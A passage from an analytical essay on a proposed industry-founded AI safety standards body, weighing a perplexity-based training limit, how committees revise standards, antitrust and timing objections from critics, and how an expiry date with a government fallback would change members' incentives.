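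Larsen and colleagues still supported the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party acted as judge. Pachocki had left open who would fill that role. They thought a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for comparing companies, and they hoped to amend a flawed first standard over time. The evidence on committees partly supports this hope. Members tend to accept extensions, such as adding Kaplan's measures to a perplexity limit, but replacing perplexity after companies had planned their training around it would be much harder.

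The founders could reduce the risk by separating the purpose of the limit from how it is measured. The charter would say that no company may go further until people can monitor its models, and the measures would be listed in an annex that an ordinary majority could change. When the authority adopted a new measure, it could keep using the old one for a year so that users could compare the scores.

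A perplexity limit would favour whichever company gains the most from reinforcement learning, but the published figures do not show which company that is. Pachocki and Kaplan both disclosed data that companies normally keep secret, which counts a little against a purely commercial motive.

### The case for letting the companies start

The perplexity exchange is also the best argument for the founders. Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic could have published those loss curves, and few people elsewhere could have spotted the flaws in the measure within two weeks. Nguyen and colleagues are wary of industry control, but they accept that expertise is increasingly concentrated in private companies and that industry could fund and staff most of what is missing.

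Speed also matters. The usual federal rulemaking process is slow, and JTC 21 had not produced a usable standard by February 2026, almost five years after it began. A company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors. OpenAI's leaders said that their pause in training in September came "at a real competitive cost", and shared rules would spread that burden across companies.

### The case against

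Gomez accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them. Cohere competes with the founders, so it has a commercial reason to complain, as does Meta, but that does not make the complaint wrong. A rule built on tests the founders already run would cost them less than it would cost their competitors. Competition law also normally covers an agreement among competitors to hold back their best products, whatever the motive.

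The timing also supports the critics. The three companies had been discussing a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Outsiders therefore missed the stage when they could most easily have changed the agenda.

Bill Gates said that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nguyen and colleagues explain why the industry's expertise does not answer that objection. They think industry cannot supply its own neutral convener, and they want a small coalition of research, civil-society and measurement organisations to draft a fuller design with the companies and the government. This timing seems right to me, because the founders' knowledge is useful at every stage but their control matters most before the charter is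 written.

### An expiry date and a fallback

Most of these rules help only if members are willing to use them. An expiry date could give members who prefer the old version a reason to agree to a revision.

In the earlier committee of ten, one member would lose 30 from a change that helped the other nine. Suppose the standard lapses after three years unless the committee renews it, and that having a standard is worth 40 to this member because regulators accept it as evidence of compliance. The revised standard is worth 40 − 30 = 10 to the member and having no standard is worth 0, so the member agrees to the revision.

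The calculation may differ for a safety standard, because a developer might prefer to have no standard. If complying with the old version costs the tenth member 20, complying with the revised version costs it 50, and letting the standard lapse costs it nothing, the member will wait for the standard to expire. The expiry rule works only if the standard would be replaced by something the member likes less, such as a government rule that would cost it 60. The European Commission has such a fallback in its power to write common specifications. The American companies' plan has none, because nobody outside the authority would have the power to impose one.
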